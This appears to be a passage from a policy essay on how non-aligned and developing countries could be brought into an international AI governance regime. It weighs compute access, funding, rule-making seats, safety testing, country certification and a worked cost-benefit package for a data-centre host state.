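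An effective regime would therefore need cooperation from perhaps one or two dozen of the 120 non-aligned states in the next few years. Many of the 32 countries known to have data centres specialised for AI are outside the movement. For the remaining members, the case for a say rests more on fairness than on necessity, because a rule that can be enforced without the consent of a country such as Chad can still be unfair to it.

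### What the South Centre asked for

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) made seven requests at the UN meeting in Geneva that July:

- control over the use of national data to train AI, and a fair share of the benefits
- money for infrastructure, including from the proposed Global Fund on AI
- more partnerships for training and skills, including among developing countries
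- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology
- support for open-source AI that countries can adapt to local needs
- national regulations that work together without being identical
- a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation

None of the seven terms would require the leading developers to slow down. The fourth goes further than the G77 did in its 2026 statements, where it did not ask for duties on the owners of AI models. It is also probably the least realistic, given what happened to compulsory transfer in the seabed treaty.

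The other requests are easier to turn into an offer. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources to build AI, access to finished systems, and the income from those systems. They also warn that a powerful state could use such benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers a similar exchange from the US government's perspective and suggests that offering money or monitored access to closed models could make possible agreements that benefit everyone who joins. A recipient may view the same offer differently depending on whether it could realistically refuse.

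### Models, chips and money

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that the G7 create "enforceable guarantees" of access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Four months later Washington's order shut off Anthropic's newest models worldwide, the kind of event a buyer would want a guarantee against. But the other six G7 members can't guarantee access to an American model, so Washington would have to make that promise.

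Access over the internet costs relatively little and gets cheaper every year. It also poses the least danger, because the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse. It might satisfy a health ministry that wants a diagnostic tool, but not a government that fears another shutdown and wants its own copy of the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a compromise in which developers share increasingly capable models as they show that doing so is safe, and hold back those that pose credible threats. This would keep most of the benefits of open weights. But somebody has to decide what counts as safe, and users can change a model after its release. If only American and Chinese officials decided, other governments would soon suspect them of protecting their own companies' sales.

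*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends providing chips through shared public facilities, with development banks and donors helping to pay for institutions in poorer countries. The facilities would publish their access rules, and contracts would protect users' data and let users move their work elsewhere. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $26 million. A facility of that size could run and adapt models for several countries, but it would take nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore add little to the risk of a new frontier model being trained, though staff would still have to watch for users fine-tuning an existing one to do harm. Bangladesh or DR Congo might find this attractive, but India and the Gulf states want their own chips.

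The **Global Fund on AI** is the main funding proposal. Guterres suggested $3 billion, or about $22 million for each of the G77's 134 members if split equally, which is not quite enough to rent 1,000 H100s for a year. The fund would make more difference if it concentrated on the poorest members, but then it would do nothing to win over the states with large data centres. Money doesn't spread dangerous capabilities by itself, though a recipient could spend it on chips.

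Its bigger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a more ambitious "Windfall Trust" that would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to projects that benefit everyone. Even a 1% levy on Anthropic's computing spending, at its late 2026 rate, would raise nearly $400 million a year. Fixed contributions worked for the ozone fund, but the government that would have to collect most of the AI contributions has rejected global regulation of AI.

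### Seats, testing and later duties

Giving the movement's members a part in drafting the rules would cost much less. Funding three specialists from each of the 120 members, at $100,000 per specialist, would cost $36 million a year. Barbados, Pakistan and South Africa have asked for a say in the rules, so they should value such an offer. Nigeria might care more about what the rules prohibit.

Finding the specialists may be harder than paying them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and describes how many of the best researchers move abroad. Delegates would also need real votes. The ozone fund requires a majority of both developing and industrial countries, and a similar rule for changes to an AI threshold would prevent either group from imposing a change on the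 other. Such votes need not reveal how anyone trains a model, so they carry little risk of spreading dangerous knowledge.

Help with **safety testing** would serve both sides. A regional institute with 40 staff at $100,000 each and 100 rented H100s would cost less than $7 million a year. It could look for failures in local languages and payment systems that foreign evaluators might miss. Some governments need this help. Okolo and Raji found that a Nigerian bill on AI required risk assessments but did not sort systems by how dangerous they were. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons are more sensitive, because a successful test would produce instructions for doing so. A few secure laboratories could run those tests and share only the results.

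Duties could also **start later for countries with less computing power**. The ozone treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years, but a fixed delay would suit AI badly because a country could buy enough chips for frontier training long before the delay ended. A chip threshold would be better. For example, the full rules could apply once a country had the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Below that level, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least nine months, which would give inspectors time to notice it. Most NAM members would have almost no duties at first, while India and the Emirates would be subject to the full rules from the start.

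This fits the argument in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. The main danger is that a company could split a large training run among several exempt countries, so even exempt countries would have to report who was renting their chips.

### Certifying countries

The most detailed plan for getting countries to join relies more on trade than on gifts. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

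1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and regulates its own companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has suitable rules and enforces them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that involve AI from uncertified ones, and can also refuse to sell them chips.

Similarly, the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's aviation regulator does not meet international safety standards. One option in the proposal is to make the trade bans a condition of certification. Members would then have to punish outsiders unless the members agreed to change the rules, whereas the usual problem with a treaty is getting anyone to enforce it.

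A country without AI regulators could join fairly easily, because the organisation could monitor companies on its behalf. The board would include states with and without frontier developers, but frontier states would inspect their own companies to keep technical secrets from spreading. A Kenyan company might therefore face international monitors while OpenAI dealt only with American officials. Kenya would have asked for the monitors, but the unequal treatment could still remind people of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

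The thresholds have dated quickly. Trager and colleagues, for example, suggested licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A thousand H100s can now complete a training run of that size in a month for about $2 million, so the rule would cover many universities. Trager and colleagues expected that the figure would be adjusted over time, so a vote on adjustments would be one of the most valuable things a non-aligned state could obtain.

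The trade ban is both the plan's strength and its main problem. An Indian software company that lost its European customers would quickly press its government to seek certification. But customs officials can't easily tell which AI model helped to write a piece of software. The ban also depends on large markets taking part, and the proposal acknowledges that the departure of a few could set off a collapse.

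The United States would probably not join at present. Members would then have to ban American AI products or exempt them. Few governments would choose a ban, and with an exemption the scheme would put pressure on Kenya but not on the country with the most frontier developers. Non-aligned states would have good reason to reject a scheme with that exemption.

### A shared developer

Ho and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and shares it with its members. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and to the nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel that countries can draw on if their normal supply fails.

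The Collaborative could offer lower prices and models that suit local languages, and reserve membership for states that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues thought its technology might also help defenders, for instance by fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did something similar in 2026, but Anthropic and later the US government chose the participants, whereas a Collaborative would leave that decision to its members.

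The obvious risk is sharing dangerous technology, since a model good enough to find flaws in every member's power grid could also help attack those grids. The authors suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, but voting on such exclusions would be very awkward in any body with a wide membership. They also doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries that lack infrastructure and skills. The South Centre agrees that access without the ability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion".

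Cost had become at least as serious an obstacle by late 2026. The ozone fund has paid out $4.3 billion in more than thirty years, about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in 40 days. A Collaborative for developing countries could hardly afford to stay at the frontier, but it could negotiate bulk contracts with companies that do.

Recent proposals still include joint development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would buy a cluster together and train a frontier model on it. Users in member countries could reach the model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could hold a copy and provide access. Sharing with the Global South is a separate question in this plan. One possibility is a deal like those on biodiversity, in which poorer countries receive benefits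 in return for something they hold.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, also takes up joint development, and its co-authors include people who worked on each of the 2023 plans. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), places more emphasis on poorer countries. It combines a share of AI's economic gains, technology transfer and controls on dangerous capabilities, so that access comes with safety conditions. Adan also co-wrote the 2023 paper on bystanders.

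### A package for a country with data centres

Consider an imaginary non-aligned country that has 50,000 H100s but no frontier developer, and wants to buy another 50,000. If it rents out 80% of its chips at $2.95 an hour, they bring in

50,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $2.95 ≈ $1.03 billion a year.

Much of this pays for chips and electricity or goes to foreign investors. Suppose the country keeps about a fifth, or $200 million, as wages, taxes and profit.

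Under the package, the country would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, report where its chips are, and stop anyone from passing them to banned buyers. It would also admit inspectors who visit American and Chinese sites too, and drop its plan to train its own frontier models. In return it would get the extra chips, cheap access to models, help with safety testing and a vote on future thresholds. The table assigns invented but plausible values to everything except the vote.

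| Item | Yearly value to the country |
|---|---|
| The 50,000 chips it already has | $200 million |
| Another 50,000 chips | $200 million |
| Customers who leave to avoid monitoring (10%) | −$40 million |
| Inspections and record-keeping | −$10 million |
| The abandoned plan for its own frontier models | −$50 million |
| Model access and help with testing | $20 million |
| **Total if it joins** | **$320 million** |

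If the country stays out, it keeps the original $200 million and may still get the extra chips through a separate deal. With w as the chance of such a deal, it should join if

320 > 200 + 200w,

which means if w is below 60%. Lower global risk doesn't appear in the calculation because the country would enjoy that whether it joined or not, unless its own refusal caused the regime to fail.

The result depends heavily on the details. If the country joined and the promised chips never came, it would end up with only $140 million, less than if it had refused. It should therefore insist that its duties begin only after the chips arrive, or that they lapse if the chips don't come. If members also imposed a trade ban that cost outsiders $100 million a year, the country would do better to join even if it were certain of a separate deal. Its government would then sign, but would probably look for ways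 around the rules.

Staying out could also be profitable. The country's existing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, and a developer that couldn't get a licence elsewhere might pay double the usual rent. Even if the country kept only half of the extra $1.03 billion, it would earn more than twice as much as under the package. Exporters could refuse to replace its chips as they aged, but by then it might have hosted several prohibited runs. Exporters would do better to agree on the conditions before shipping the chips.

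The package would appeal most to a country that has some data centres but no favoured relationship with Washington. It offers less to the United Arab Emirates, which already gets chips through its own deal and so has a w close to 1. The Emirates might care more about a binding promise that a future American president won't cancel its licences. The states whose cooperation matters most tend to have the best alternatives, so extra chips alone may not win them over.
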